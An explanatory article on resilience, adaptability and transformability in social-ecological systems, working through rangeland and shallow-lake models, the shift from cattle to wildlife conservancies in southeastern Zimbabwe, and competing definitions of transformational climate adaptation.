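# Adaptability and Transformability in Social-Ecological Systems

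## What are resilience, adaptability and transformability?

Resilience, adaptability and transformability are properties that ecologists and social scientists use to explain how a social-ecological system responds to change. A social-ecological system is a group of people together with the ecosystems they depend on, such as a fishery and its fishing towns or a river basin and its farms. Researchers treat the people and ecosystems as one system because each keeps altering the other. Resilience is the capacity of such a system to absorb disturbance and reorganize while keeping the same function, structure, feedbacks and identity. Adaptability is the capacity of the people in the system to manage its resilience. Transformability is the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when the existing one has become untenable.

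The standard source for all three definitions is *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004), a short theoretical paper that grew out of meetings of the Resilience Alliance, a research network. Resilience in this sense can be good or bad. *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience* (Walker, Gunderson and colleagues, 2006) gives harsh dictatorships and the parts of the Sahel that have turned to desert as examples of undesirable systems that can be very resilient. Whether people should protect a system's resilience or try to break it down depends on whether they want to keep what they have, and people in the same place often disagree about that.

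### Constancy and persistence

The concept of resilience goes back to the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling. Ecologists before him had mostly studied populations close to equilibrium, partly because the mathematics is easier there. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) proposed distinguishing resilience from stability. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is a system's ability to absorb change and still maintain the same relationships between populations.

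Holling's main example of the difference between stability and resilience was the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the conifer forests of eastern Canada. Six outbreaks had occurred there since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks the budworm is very rare, and balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. Once the fir is mature, a run of unusually dry years lets the budworm multiply faster than its predators and parasites can control it, and it destroys most of the mature fir. The budworm population then collapses for lack of food, while spruce and birch spread and young fir grows back. The forest is unstable, yet the same species have lived together in it for centuries, and Holling argued that they persist because of these violent swings in their numbers.

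Holling's opposite case was the lake trout of Lake Michigan. Catches stayed around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then fell to almost nothing by the 1950s. The apparent trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built and was still scarce when the trout collapsed. Holling thought that decades of fishing had worn down the stock's resilience without any sign of it in the catch, and that some other shock would have caused the same collapse if the lamprey had not come. The historical record does not quite prove this, because the chemistry of the lakes was changing and foreign competitors were arriving in the same decades. The lasting warning for managers is that a policy of taking the largest steady harvest may make a system more constant but less able to survive a surprise.

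Both meanings of resilience are still in use. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, point out that the ecologist Stuart Pimm defined resilience as the speed of return to equilibrium, which Holling had called stability. They explain their own meaning with a raft. As someone stacks weight on top of it, the raft floats at much the same angle for a long time, but its passengers can move about less and less without tipping it, and eventually it flips. How quickly the raft stops rocking after a small push is a poor guide to how close it is to flipping.

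### A rangeland with more than one regime

A rangeland, the example Walker and his co-authors use, illustrates the remaining terms. Its state variables are the amounts of grass, shrubs and livestock, which together describe it at any moment. Weather, prices and ranchers' decisions keep changing them, but the amounts tend to stay within a certain set of combinations, such as plenty of grass, few shrubs and many cattle. Such a set is a regime (also called a basin of attraction or stability domain). A rangeland may have a second regime, with little grass, many shrubs and few cattle.

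Feedbacks hold each regime together. *Grazing Management, Resilience, and the Dynamics of a Fire-driven Rangeland System* (Anderies, Janssen and Walker, 2002) models these feedbacks, drawing on Australian experience. Grass and shrubs compete for scarce water. Dead grass fuels fires that kill shrubs, so thick grass helps more grass grow. Sheep and cattle eat mostly grass, so heavy grazing leaves less fuel and fires become rare. Shrubs then spread and take the water, leaving even less grass to carry the next fire.

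The grass half of their model is small enough to work through. A grass plant has shoots, which capture sunlight, and a crown of roots and growing points, which captures water and nutrients. Write *s* for the shoots, as a share of the most the land can carry, *c* for the crown, and *g* for grazing pressure, the rate at which animals remove shoots. With the values that Anderies and colleagues chose for their illustration, the equations become:

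d*c*/d*t* = *s* − *c*

d*s*/d*t* = *c*(0.3 + 3*s*)(1 − *s*) − *gs*

Shoots build the crown, which otherwise dies back. The crown produces shoots, and shoots speed up their own growth until they fill the space. The grass stops changing when *c* equals *s* and either *s* is zero or (0.3 + 3*s*)(1 − *s*) equals *g*. At a grazing pressure of 0.6, grass settles at 77% of its maximum unless something first pushes it below a threshold of 13%, in which case it dies out. At a grazing pressure of 0.8, it settles at 64% and the threshold rises to 26%. If a drought then kills two thirds of the grass, crown and shoots alike, the lightly grazed pasture drops to about 26% and grows back. The heavily grazed pasture drops to 21%, below its threshold, and dies out, although it looked only somewhat thinner before the drought.

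Grazing pressure is the controlling variable, which determines the regime the system tends towards. Above a threshold of about 0.91, the model's only equilibrium is bare ground. Once the grass has almost vanished, reducing grazing to 0.9 does not bring it back. It recovers only when grazing falls below 0.3. This gap between the thresholds for collapse and recovery is called hysteresis, and shrubs widen it. In the full model, a heavily grazed pasture without shrubs could recover if the animals were removed, but established shrubs can suppress the grass even then. Anderies and colleagues wanted to capture qualitative behavior rather than represent any real property, and they warn that resilience in such a model may bear little relation to resilience in a real system.

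A stability landscape maps all the regimes open to a system with given state variables, and the thresholds between them. It is usually drawn as a surface with hollows for the regimes and a ball for the system's current state. A disturbance such as a drought can push the ball across a threshold. A change in a controlling variable can also reshape the surface, moving a threshold past the ball even if the ball has hardly moved. Both result in a regime shift. In ecosystems, controlling variables such as soils, lake sediments and long-lived plants tend to change slowly, so they are easy to neglect.

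Two long experiments in real grasslands broadly fit this picture. Holling cited a 17-year experiment in the arid western United States, in which removing the cattle did not bring back the grass once trees had grown large and dense enough to use up the moisture. Collins, Nippert and colleagues (2021), in *Fire frequency, state change and hysteresis in tallgrass prairie*, call evidence of hysteresis rare and report one of the few long field tests, from Konza Prairie in Kansas. In 2001 they began annual burning in two watersheds that had seldom burned since 1978, and stopped it in two others. After 19 years of annual burning, grass had recovered strongly on the first pair, but the shrubs were still there. On the second pair, grass held steady for eight years before falling sharply, while shrubs arrived late and unevenly. The vegetation followed different paths in the two directions, as hysteresis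 predicts. However, there were only two watersheds for each change, and neither cattle nor bison had grazed them for half a century, so the experiment tests the effect of fire but not of grazing.

A system that recovers slowly and a system with two regimes can produce the same record for a long time. Ludwig and his co-authors note that what looks like a permanent shrubland over a few decades may prove to be a grassland recovering very slowly. On the Tibetan Plateau, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Does restoration of degraded grasslands follow the theory of multiple stable states?*, found that lightly and moderately damaged soils returned to health quickly under restoration. Heavily damaged grasslands, which earlier work had placed beyond a point of no return, needed longer, mainly because their soils recovered slowly. For the people who live on such land, a delay of several decades may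 be as bad as an irreversible loss, but the difference matters to the theory. There may also be more than two regimes. Long-term records from the Jornada Basin in the Chihuahuan Desert show a change from grassland in the 1850s to shrubland in the 1990s, and *Mechanisms and drivers of alternative shrubland states* adds that one type of shrub has also replaced another there.

### Four aspects of resilience, and what people can do about each

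The 2004 paper divides resilience into four aspects and defines adaptability by what people can do to each of them.

Latitude is how far the system can change before it loses the ability to recover, or the width of the hollow in the picture. In the grass model, it shrinks from 64 percentage points to 38 as grazing pressure rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Ranchers can widen it again by cutting their herds. A second aspect, resistance, is how hard the system is to move, or the depth of the hollow. People can raise it so that a given shock has less effect. Precariousness is how close the system is to a threshold, and people can change it by moving the system itself, for example by clearing shrubs. These three can offset one another. The human body is precarious because its temperature is very near the lethal limit, but a hundred million years of selection in warm-blooded animals have produced regulation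 strong enough to make crossing that limit unlikely. Walker and colleagues expect fisheries and farmland to cross thresholds more often because they have not gone through such selection.

The fourth aspect is how larger and smaller scales affect the one under study. In the rangelands of New South Wales, a government floor price for wool protected individual graziers from market swings. It also led to a huge stockpile of wool, which made the region and the whole industry more fragile and eventually hurt many of the same graziers. For this aspect, adaptability means managing the links between scales so that losses stay small and local.

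People can help a lake that fertilizer has turned murky become clear again in two ways. Managers can chemically bind the phosphate in the water, which moves the lake towards the clear regime without changing the stability landscape. Farmers in the catchment can instead reduce the phosphorus in their soils, which changes the stability landscape by shrinking the murky regime and expanding the clear one. Both count as adaptability, as does weakening a regime that people want to leave.

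Adaptability is a property of the people in a social-ecological system, because the system as a whole, like a market, has no intentions. According to the 2006 paper, people gain adaptability from money, skills, infrastructure and natural resources, along with institutions, leadership, social networks and trust.

"Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social-ecological Systems" (2004) describes the landscape as a metaphor that does not fit many systems, particularly those that combine social and ecological parts across several scales. Some systems move in cycles and have no resting point. The paper advises against measuring latitude, resistance and precariousness separately, since each depends on the others, but describes a careful qualitative judgment of all of them as possible and useful.

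### Changing the landscape itself

Transformability matters when those options run out. Walker and his co-authors define it as people's ability to build a "fundamentally new system" once the old one can no longer continue, whether the reasons are ecological, economic, social or political. In the rangeland example, people stop trying to move between regimes or reshape them and instead introduce new state variables, which produce a new stability landscape.

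The 2004 paper uses southeastern Zimbabwe as its example of transformation. After decades of cattle ranching, the vegetation had changed to the disadvantage of livestock, and the terms of trade had declined. A severe drought in the early 1980s set off the transformation. Many separate cattle ranches became a few wildlife conservancies, whose members removed the livestock and fences and managed the land together for tourism and hunting. A description of the system now had to include wildlife and visitors, not just grass, shrubs and cattle. The scale had also changed, from the single ranch to the shared conservancy. By contrast, a rancher who replaces sheep with goats has adapted, because the business is still livestock. The paper acknowledges that the line between adaptation and transformation can be fuzzy.

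The new system in Zimbabwe also ran into trouble once it existed. According to the first paper, higher-level autocratic rule dragged it back. The second paper uses the region as an example of a reorganization that outside pressures cut short.

### The adaptive cycle and panarchy

Resilience researchers connect the three capacities to the adaptive cycle, a general account of how systems change over time in four phases. In the growth phase, resources are plentiful and the system builds structure quickly. In the conservation phase, growth slows, existing structures lock up resources, and the system becomes more efficient, more tightly connected and less flexible. A disturbance such as a fire, a pest or a market crash then starts the release phase, in which the structure collapses and frees its resources. In the reorganization phase, those resources recombine, and new arrangements that had no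 chance before may take hold. The next growth phase may resemble the last one or differ greatly from it.

A forest fits this sequence well, and the 2004 paper calls the cycle a "metaphor" drawn from observed changes, with no fixed order or period. The 2006 paper lists exceptions. A bog can turn into a forest as material slowly builds up, with no collapse in between. A hurricane can flatten a young forest that never reached the conservation phase. Democratic elections regularly break up one set of controls and let in new people without great loss of resources. Because the cycle permits so many routes, it is hard to refute, and it is more useful for suggesting questions about a system than for predicting what comes next.

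Panarchy is the name for adaptive cycles nested across scales, from a patch of trees to a landscape, or from a household to a nation. Resilience researchers call the influence of a larger scale on a smaller one "memory". After a fire, for example, seeds that survive in the soil or blow in from the surrounding forest largely determine what grows back, and organizations and institutions can similarly shape how a village recovers from a disaster. Change that spreads from a smaller scale to a larger one is called "revolt". For example, a pest outbreak in one stand of trees can spread through the whole landscape when neighboring stands are all the same age, whereas a patchwork of different ages would stop it.

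### What became of the propositions

The 2006 paper condensed these ideas into 14 propositions drawn from 15 regional case studies. It described them as too loosely defined to be formal hypotheses and expressed the hope that other researchers would test, modify or reject them. *Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later* (MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 627 publications that had cited the 2006 paper by July 2019. Of these, 302 cited it only for general definitions, and 253 referred to at least one proposition. The review recorded how far researchers had used, tested, developed or criticized each proposition. These records show how much attention each one received, which does not establish whether it is true.

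The best-supported idea links diversity to resilience. If several species do the same job but react differently to a disturbance, the job still gets done when one of them fails. MathisonSlee and colleagues cite a review that finds this link well documented in ecology but less studied in social systems, where too much diversity may slow adaptation. Researchers have also tested and developed the propositions about slow variables, learning, and the sources of adaptability, with little criticism. This work is limited, however, because only three of 20 articles on fast and slow variables engaged with the proposition itself, and most articles that cited the sources of adaptability simply assumed them.

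Researchers in fields as distant as archaeology and engineering have used the adaptive cycle, mostly to organize a narrative. One group of archaeologists doubted that they could tell its phases apart in their material. The cycle also implies that resilience declines before a collapse, but a study of past collapses found that this had not always happened. The reviewers found no tests of the claims about panarchy, and few authors discussed memory or revolt explicitly.

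Three propositions met heavy criticism. The first is the "rule of hand", the claim that three to five variables are enough to explain the critical changes in any social-ecological system. Critics called it reductionist and said that it depends on educated guesses about which variables to pick. The second is that a single framework can cover ecological and social dynamics. Some social scientists object that societies differ too much from ecosystems, and that the framework leaves out qualitative research. The third is the definition of transformation as a change in a system's state variables and scales. MathisonSlee and her co-authors conclude that this definition has not held up over time, because researchers have both criticized it and used the word in other ways.

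## What separates adapting from becoming a different system?

Resilience researchers usually say that people have adapted a system if it keeps its identity through a change, and transformed it if they replace that identity. Switching from sheep to goats is clearly adaptation, while switching from cattle to wildlife tourism is clearly transformation. Regime shifts are harder to classify. Restoring a murky lake to clear water moves it from one regime to another, but people can still describe the lake by the same quantities. The field's main texts disagree about whether this adapts the old system or creates a new one.

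### Three versions of the boundary

In 2004, Walker and colleagues treated regime shifts as a matter of adaptability, which in their account includes moving a system from one regime to another, creating desirable regimes and eliminating undesirable ones. Transformation starts only when people replace the system's state variables or add new ones, for example by finding a new way of making a living.

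In *Resilience Thinking*, Folke, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2010) drew the line elsewhere. They described adaptability as the capacity to adjust within the current regime, and transformability as the capacity to cross thresholds into new courses of development. By that wording, people who clear a murky lake show transformability because they move it across a threshold. But the paper's glossary describes transformability as changing the stability landscape itself, which is closer to the 2004 version, so a reader can cite the paper for either boundary.

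Other researchers treated regime shifts as a separate category. *Collapse and Reorganization in Social-Ecological Systems* (Abel, Cumming and Anderies, 2006) distinguished three outcomes of a collapse. The system can reorganize within the same regime, shift to another regime with the same state variables, or transform into a system with different variables, feedbacks and scale. *Building resilient pathways to transformation when "no one is in charge"* (Abel, Wise and colleagues, 2016) applied a similar distinction to farming in Australia's Murray-Darling Basin. Irrigators who pump out salty groundwater to protect their orchards are adjusting within a regime. Replacing the orchards with irrigated annual crops is a regime shift, because feedbacks on the same controlling variables stabilize the new farm. Building a solar farm on the land transforms the system, giving it different outputs, controlling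 variables and thresholds.

The test changed slightly between 2004 and 2016, from one based on the state variables that describe a system to one based on the controlling variables that govern it. The two tests usually agree, but neither settles every case. For example, Abel and colleagues list salinized farmland both as an alternative regime of the irrigation system and as an unintended transformation.

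### A lake with two regimes

A small model makes the competing definitions easier to compare. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999) developed it in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, and Gromov and Upmann (2021), in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, credit them with giving the study of such lakes a firm mathematical basis. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, rescaled the model so that it fits on one line:

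d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *bx* + *x*²/(1 + *x*²)

Here *x* is the phosphorus in the water and its algae, and *a* is the inflow from farms and sewage. The loss rate *b* covers phosphorus that settles, flows out or ends up in other organisms. The last term is phosphorus that the lake recycles, mostly from its sediment. Recycling is slight while the water is clean, rises steeply at intermediate phosphorus levels and then levels off. Algae strengthen the effect when they shade out the plants on the lake bed, since the water fleas that graze on algae disappear with the plants.

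Phosphorus in the lake is steady when gains and losses balance, so that *a* = *bx* − *x*²/(1 + *x*²). Suppose that *b* is 0.52 and the inflow to a clear lake slowly grows. Phosphorus reaches about 0.31 when the inflow reaches 0.074. Beyond that inflow the clear regime no longer exists, and phosphorus climbs to about 1.44. Cutting the inflow back to 0.07 lowers phosphorus only slightly. The lake clears only when the inflow falls below about 0.020, roughly a quarter of the level at which it turned murky. Between inflows of about 0.020 and 0.074, the lake can be in either regime, depending on its history.

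With a loss rate of 0.4, no cut in inflow is enough to restore a lake that has settled at a high phosphorus level. If the inflow is zero, any resting point other than *x* = 0 must satisfy *x*² − *x*/*b* + 1 = 0, which has real solutions only when *b* is at most 0.5. For *b* = 0.4, the solutions are 0.5 and 2. Even with no inflow, a lake that starts with more than 0.5 units of phosphorus moves towards 2 and stays there, while one that starts with less falls to zero. A lake with a loss rate above about 0.65 has only one regime at any given inflow, so its phosphorus rises and falls smoothly as the inflow changes.

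Real lakes can be slow to respond in much this way. Jacqui Meyers of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, summarizes the record of Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering the lake by 80% in 1973. The lake still had oxygen-free conditions in 1981 because its sediment was still releasing phosphorus. As with the shrublands, eight years of data cannot rule out a slow recovery, but they show that a lake may not recover quickly after the inflow is cut.

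People who live beside the trapped lake, where *b* is 0.4, can change its state by chemically binding phosphate until *x* falls below the threshold. That threshold is 0.5 with no inflow and about 0.41 with an inflow of 0.02, so they have to bind more phosphate if the farms keep polluting. Or they can reshape the stability landscape by raising *b*. Mäler and colleagues suggest releasing certain fish to change the lake's fauna. Raising *b* to 0.52 would make cuts in inflow effective again, and raising it above 0.65 would remove the separate murky regime.

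They can also stop depending on clear water. Suppose the town lives on angling and swimming, and its residents build up businesses that do as well beside a murky lake as beside a clear one. This changes the larger system of town and lake, in which income used to fall as phosphorus rose, even though the water and the equation for phosphorus stay the same. A few families with a sideline would not transform the system, because the town's income would still depend mainly on the state of the lake. If most of that income came from the new businesses, the feedback would be gone, along with much of the pressure on farmers to limit their runoff.

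The three versions of the boundary sort these options differently.

| What people do | 2004 version | 2010 version | 2016 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the inflow so that a clear lake stays clear | Adaptability | Adaptability | Adjustment within a regime |
| Bring a murky lake back to the clear regime | Adaptability | Transformability | Regime shift |
| Replace the income that depended on clear water | Transformability | Transformability | Transformation |

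The economics that Mäler and colleagues added to the model supports keeping the last two rows separate. They assumed a loss rate of 0.6 and a community that gains from releasing phosphorus but suffers from murky water. If the community gives clear water a weight of 1, its best choice is a clear lake with a total inflow of 0.1. If the weight falls to about 0.36 or less, the best choice is a murky lake. A change in livelihoods could therefore lead people to choose the regime they were trying to escape, even if the lake's dynamics stayed the same.

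Their model also shows why adaptability has to be collective. If two communities share the lake and each sets its own inflow, they may settle on a clear lake or on a murky one with a total inflow of 0.21. Both would be better off with the clear lake, but neither can gain by cutting back alone. If they later agree to cooperate, they have to bring the inflow below 0.09 before they can return to 0.1.

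### From cattle to wildlife in southeastern Zimbabwe

The history of the wildlife conservancies in southeastern Zimbabwe is more complicated than the short account in the 2004 paper, in both its causes and its outcome. Large-scale cattle ranching began there in about 1912 and depended on government subsidies in its early decades. Abel, Cumming and Anderies attribute its decline to the combined effects of war, foot-and-mouth disease, a long run of dry years and the withdrawal of state support after independence in 1980. By one measure, policy went from raising the price of beef in 1981 (+20.7) to lowering it in 1990 (−19.7). Wildlife ranching had been developing as an alternative since 1960, and a 1975 law had given landowners control over the wildlife on their land and the income from it.

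The drought of the early 1980s was followed by another in 1991–92, which forced ranchers to sell cattle they could not afford to replace. Ranchers who could not imagine another business sold their land, some of it to newcomers who invested in tourism. But drought does not fully explain when the Savé Valley Conservancy, the most notable of the new reserves, was formed. According to *Save Valley Conservancy* (2021), 18 ranchers signed its constitution in June 1991, before the rains failed at the end of that year. They had come together because of black rhinoceros. The Beit Trust, a charity with money for rhinoceros conservation, paid for a fence around the whole area on condition that the ranchers took down the fences between their properties.

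The ranchers removed those fences and reintroduced about 3,950 animals of 14 species to an area of 3,450 square kilometers. *Ecological and financial impacts of illegal bushmeat trade in Zimbabwe* describes rapid growth in wildlife and in income from tourism and hunting during the 1990s. This was a transformation by any of the three definitions, but it did not change the pattern of land ownership. The constitution left each ranch sovereign, and farmers on the neighboring communal lands did not gain the rights over wildlife that commercial landowners had.

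Land ownership then became the decisive issue. Global Press Journal reports that under the colonial land distribution, 6,100 families of European descent held 15 million hectares of prime land, or about 2,500 hectares each. More than 800,000 indigenous families shared 16.4 million less fertile hectares, or about 20 hectares each. Farm occupations began in 2000, and the government's fast-track land reform resettled people on nine properties in the south of the conservancy, covering a third of the conservancy's area. Three settlers told the Journal they had received 65 hectares each.

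Wildlife numbers and income, which had been growing, fell. Sam Williams, who surveyed the tracks of large carnivores in and around the conservancy, wrote in Africa Geographic that their density was 98% lower on resettled land than on land that was still privately owned. He compared different areas rather than the same area before and after resettlement, but the resettled farms had belonged to the same conservancy, so land reform is the most likely reason for most of the difference.

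A similar attempt near the Shashe and Limpopo rivers left the settlers badly off too. After 2001, 300 families moved with their livestock onto two ranches that had switched from cattle to wildlife in the 1980s. The government did not deliver the fencing, water and cattle dips it had planned. Drought followed, and the settlers lost their animals to starvation and to diseases from wildlife, while poachers depleted the game. Each family had 157 hectares, but Abel, Cumming and Anderies estimated that a household in the region needed about 500 to live without outside help. The old system was gone, but by 2006 no workable new one had replaced it.

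These events illustrate the difference between deliberate and forced transformation. A transformation is deliberate if the actors in the system start it, as the ranchers did in 1991. Folke and colleagues call it forced if it is imposed on them, as land reform was on the ranchers ten years later. A forced transformation can be unintended. For example, the closure of a dairy or fruit-processing industry could cause one in the Murray-Darling Basin. It can also happen to a system in good condition. Abel, Cumming and Anderies found no sign that the Shashe-Limpopo wildlife ranches were losing resilience before land reform. However, the ranchers' interests no longer matched the government's.

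Whether a transformation counts as deliberate also depends on which actors belong to the system. Families who had wanted land for decades partly brought about the resettlement themselves. If the system includes the communal lands next door, land reform was deliberate for some of its people and forced on others.

### Spelling out a system's identity

In *An Exploratory Framework for the Empirical Measurement of Resilience*, Cumming, Barnes and colleagues (2005) define resilience as a system's ability to maintain its identity. They try to make identity something researchers can check by dividing it into four parts. Components are the pieces of the system, such as forests, ranchers or ethnic groups. Relationships, such as food webs and land rights, connect the pieces. Continuity is the system's ability to persist through space and time, helped by things like seed banks, customs and archives.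 Innovation covers the sources of new responses to change, which can help a system survive but can also destabilize it.

By one definition, a cattle ranch consists of ranchers, livestock and a harvesting relationship between them, and it loses its identity if it loses any one of these. Savé Valley lost that identity when its members gave up cattle. On the farms that the government later resettled, livestock and crops replaced wildlife tourism. Land reform therefore brought cattle back, but it did not simply reverse the earlier transformation, because the resettled land was divided into small family plots rather than returned to commercial ranching.

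Cumming and colleagues set numerical limits for a larger system, the forest region where Peru, Brazil and Bolivia meet. The region faced rapid change as governments paved a highway to the Pacific, and its people lived largely on rubber, Brazil nuts and other forest products. The limits included clearing about 25% of the forest, a 50% fall in rubber or Brazil nut production from 1990 levels, and a net loss of 10% of a forest reserve's population to migration within five years. The region would lose its identity completely only if it crossed many or all of these limits. Researchers would then draw up a few plausible futures, estimate how likely each was, and judge resilience by the chance that the region would keep its identity. The team had not yet carried out that last step, and they presented the framework as untested.

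The framework also distinguishes a system's identity from its regime. In a study of a shallow lake, phosphorus helps show which regime the water is in, but researchers would probably not treat it as part of the lake's identity. A regime shift may therefore change a system's identity or leave it intact. A town that depends on swimming and angling might lose its identity when the lake turns murky, while a farming district that uses the same lake only for irrigation might not.

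### Who draws the line, at what scale and over how long

The most obvious objection is that a system's identity depends on the observer. Cumming and colleagues accept this and call their choice of measures highly subjective. In a passage in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, a collection of readings, the identity of a regime likewise depends on societal values or normative judgments. Cumming and his colleagues would ideally have the people who live in a system choose its essential features in workshops, which is better than having researchers choose alone but does not remove disagreement. In Savé Valley in 1991, the ranchers might have listed cattle, fences and beef prices, while their neighbors might have put the division of land first, and by the neighbors' list the conservancy would have changed very little.

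Observers can also disagree when they know the same facts. Abel, Cumming and Anderies describe the Aboriginal societies of western New South Wales, who lived by hunting and gathering and shaped the vegetation with fire. After British colonization, disease killed a large part of the population and settlers cut the survivors off from their land. From the 1930s on, the authorities split up tribes and moved people into mixed reserves. Judged by livelihood and access to land, this was an extreme forced transformation. Yet Abel and colleagues also argue that cultural memory allowed the society to survive as a recognizable system and later gave people a basis for reorganizing. The two judgments are compatible because one concerns components and relationships and the other concerns continuity, so a single verdict on identity would leave out either the loss or the survival.

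Counting state variables does not avoid the problem, because the count depends on how the researcher models the system. Gromov and Upmann describe a larger version of the lake model that tracks phosphorus in the soil, water and sediment separately. If the sediment's phosphorus is held constant, this version reduces to the simple one. Letting it vary adds a state variable to the model without transforming the lake. The 2004 definition must also require that the people or the ecosystem have changed, so that new feedbacks now matter.

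Whether a change counts as a transformation also depends on the scale. The change from cattle to wildlife transformed each ranch in Savé Valley, but across the region, large private properties still stood beside crowded communal lands. The resettlement of 2000 and 2001 is more plausibly the transformation at that scale. Similarly, one irrigator in the Murray-Darling Basin can replace an orchard with solar panels while the district goes on growing fruit. Folke and colleagues argued in 2010 that transformation at smaller scales can support resilience at larger ones. This is plausible, but the argument only makes sense if the author specifies which scale is changing and which is staying the same.

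The distinction also depends on the time span. *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes Stephen Carpenter's work on lakes polluted by phosphorus that has accumulated in the surrounding soils, which he wrote is not reversible without substantial changes in soil management. As with slowly recovering grassland, a change that is permanent for anyone planning the next 50 years may look like a temporary disturbance over ten thousand years. Conversely, each of a series of small steps can look like an adjustment, although together they replace the system.

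These objections show that not every change has one correct label, but the distinction still holds as long as whoever uses it first states the system's essential components and feedbacks, its boundaries and the period in question. Otherwise, supporters of almost any reform can call it a transformation by picking a convenient variable afterwards. Stating these things first also lets observers who want different outcomes check the same claim. The three-way version from 2006 and 2016 is the most useful for this purpose because it does not force regime shifts into either of the other categories. The kinds of change also differ in practice, whatever they are called. In the trapped lake, cutting the inflow cannot restore clear water by itself, but binding enough phosphate or raising the loss rate can. A new source of income lets the town prosper while the lake stays murky.

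## When is climate adaptation transformational?

Climate change researchers use "adaptation" more broadly than resilience researchers do. For them, it covers any adjustment to the actual or expected climate, including changes so large that resilience researchers would call them transformations. They therefore draw a similar line within adaptation, between incremental adaptation, which keeps a system essentially as it is, and transformational adaptation, which changes its basic attributes. Both terms refer to things people do, whereas adaptability and transformability are capacities that people may have without using them. For example, a town that has never transformed may be unable to do so, or may have had no need.

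### Larger, newer or somewhere else

*Transformational adaptation when incremental adaptations to climate change are insufficient* (Kates, Travis and Wilbanks, 2012) reviewed 314 possible adaptations listed by the US National Research Council and found only 16 that nobody seemed to have tried anywhere in the United States. Most of the others meant doing slightly more of what people already do about droughts, floods and storms.

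Kates and his co-authors called adaptation transformational in three situations. The first is when people adopt an ordinary practice at a much larger scale or intensity. In southern Niger, farmers used to treat shoots from old tree roots as weeds. In the 1980s they began to let some grow among the crops, where the trees supplied food, fodder and fuel and sheltered the fields from wind and evaporation. The practice spread until satellites showed a green belt of about five million hectares. The second is when an adaptation is new to a region, even if it is routine elsewhere, as crop insurance was in parts of Africa. The third is when an adaptation transforms a place or moves people to another one.

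This is a broader category than transformation in resilience theory. Niger's trees may well have changed the feedbacks between farmers, soil and crops. A pilot crop insurance scheme probably would not, since the insured farmers can keep growing the same crops in the same way.

Kates and colleagues accept that the boundary is sometimes unclear. They think a sea wall is probably transformational if it is larger than the walls people traditionally build in the area and fundamentally changes how they use the coast, but probably not if it only protects existing land uses. Like resilience researchers, they add that the answer can depend on scale and time span.

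### Rights, attributes and limits

Mark Pelling's *Adaptation to Climate Change* (2011) uses political change to distinguish transformation from transition and from resilience, by which he means stability. In a transition, society changes incrementally and people exercise rights they already have. Transformation involves claims to new rights and changes in the political order. Pelling is concerned that adaptation designed to protect assets can hide the political and cultural reasons why some people are so exposed to the climate. Wolstenholme's *Adaptation as a catalyst for social change* (2026) makes the related argument that public spending to maintain the status quo keeps rising while austerity runs down the services that help people cope with shocks.

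Pelling's "resilience" is narrower than Holling's, which allows for violent change as long as the system persists. The two approaches can still be combined. To put power at the center of the analysis, Pelling and Manuel-Navarrete (2011) combined the adaptive cycle with structuration theory, a sociological account of how people and social structures shape each other.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a definition closer to resilience theory. According to the *Glossary* for its sixth and latest full assessment, incremental adaptation maintains the "essence and integrity" of a system at a given scale. Transformational adaptation changes the system's fundamental attributes "in anticipation of climate change and its impacts". As with identity, someone has to decide which attributes are fundamental.

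Read literally, the words "in anticipation" exclude Niger's farmers, who were dealing with drought and population growth rather than climate change, and a town that moves only after a flood has destroyed it. Kates and colleagues include both. *Defining and understanding transformational adaptation at different spatial scales and sectors* (2025), from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), uses "in anticipation of" in one definition and "in response to" in another. It also lists justice and positive outcomes among the attributes of transformational adaptation. Resilience researchers require neither, and for them a disastrous change can also be a transformation.

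Under the IPCC's definition, an actor reaches a limit to adaptation when adaptive action can no longer protect its objectives from intolerable risks. The limit is soft if options may exist but are currently unavailable, for example because nobody can pay for them. It is hard if no action could avoid the risk. Several villages on Alaska's eroding coasts had reached something like a soft limit by 2012. Officials had recognized for more than 15 years that villages needed to relocate, and funding had been authorized for five, but none had moved. Early estimates of the cost ranged from $20 million to $200 million for each village of 250 to 600 people.

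A limit to adaptation depends on people's objectives, whereas feedbacks determine where a threshold in resilience theory lies, whatever people want. For residents who want to stay on their present site, the rising sea may eventually set a hard limit. If they want instead to stay together, they can still move inland. The evidence on where limits lie is uneven. IISD's *Summary report, 14–27 February 2022* (2022) records the IPCC's finding that many natural systems are near their hard limits, but *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* describes the evidence on barriers and limits for coastal societies as sparse.

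The UNFCCC uses "forced transformation" for changes, such as relocation because of sea-level rise, that may follow when people pass a hard limit. Resilience researchers use the term more broadly, to include land reform in Savé Valley, where the ranchers had not reached such a limit.

### One town, four answers

A fishing town on a low coast could raise its sea wall, require raised floors in new houses, or move inland. The schemes would classify these options roughly as follows.

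| What the town does | Kates and colleagues | Pelling | IPCC | Resilience theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the wall to protect the same streets | Incremental | Resilience | Incremental | Adaptability |
| Requires raised floors in new houses | Incremental, unless the practice is new to the region | Transition, if residents use existing rights to win the rule | Incremental | Adaptability |
| Moves inland | Transformational | Depends on who gains new rights | Transformational, if it moves in anticipation | Depends on whether livelihoods and feedbacks change |

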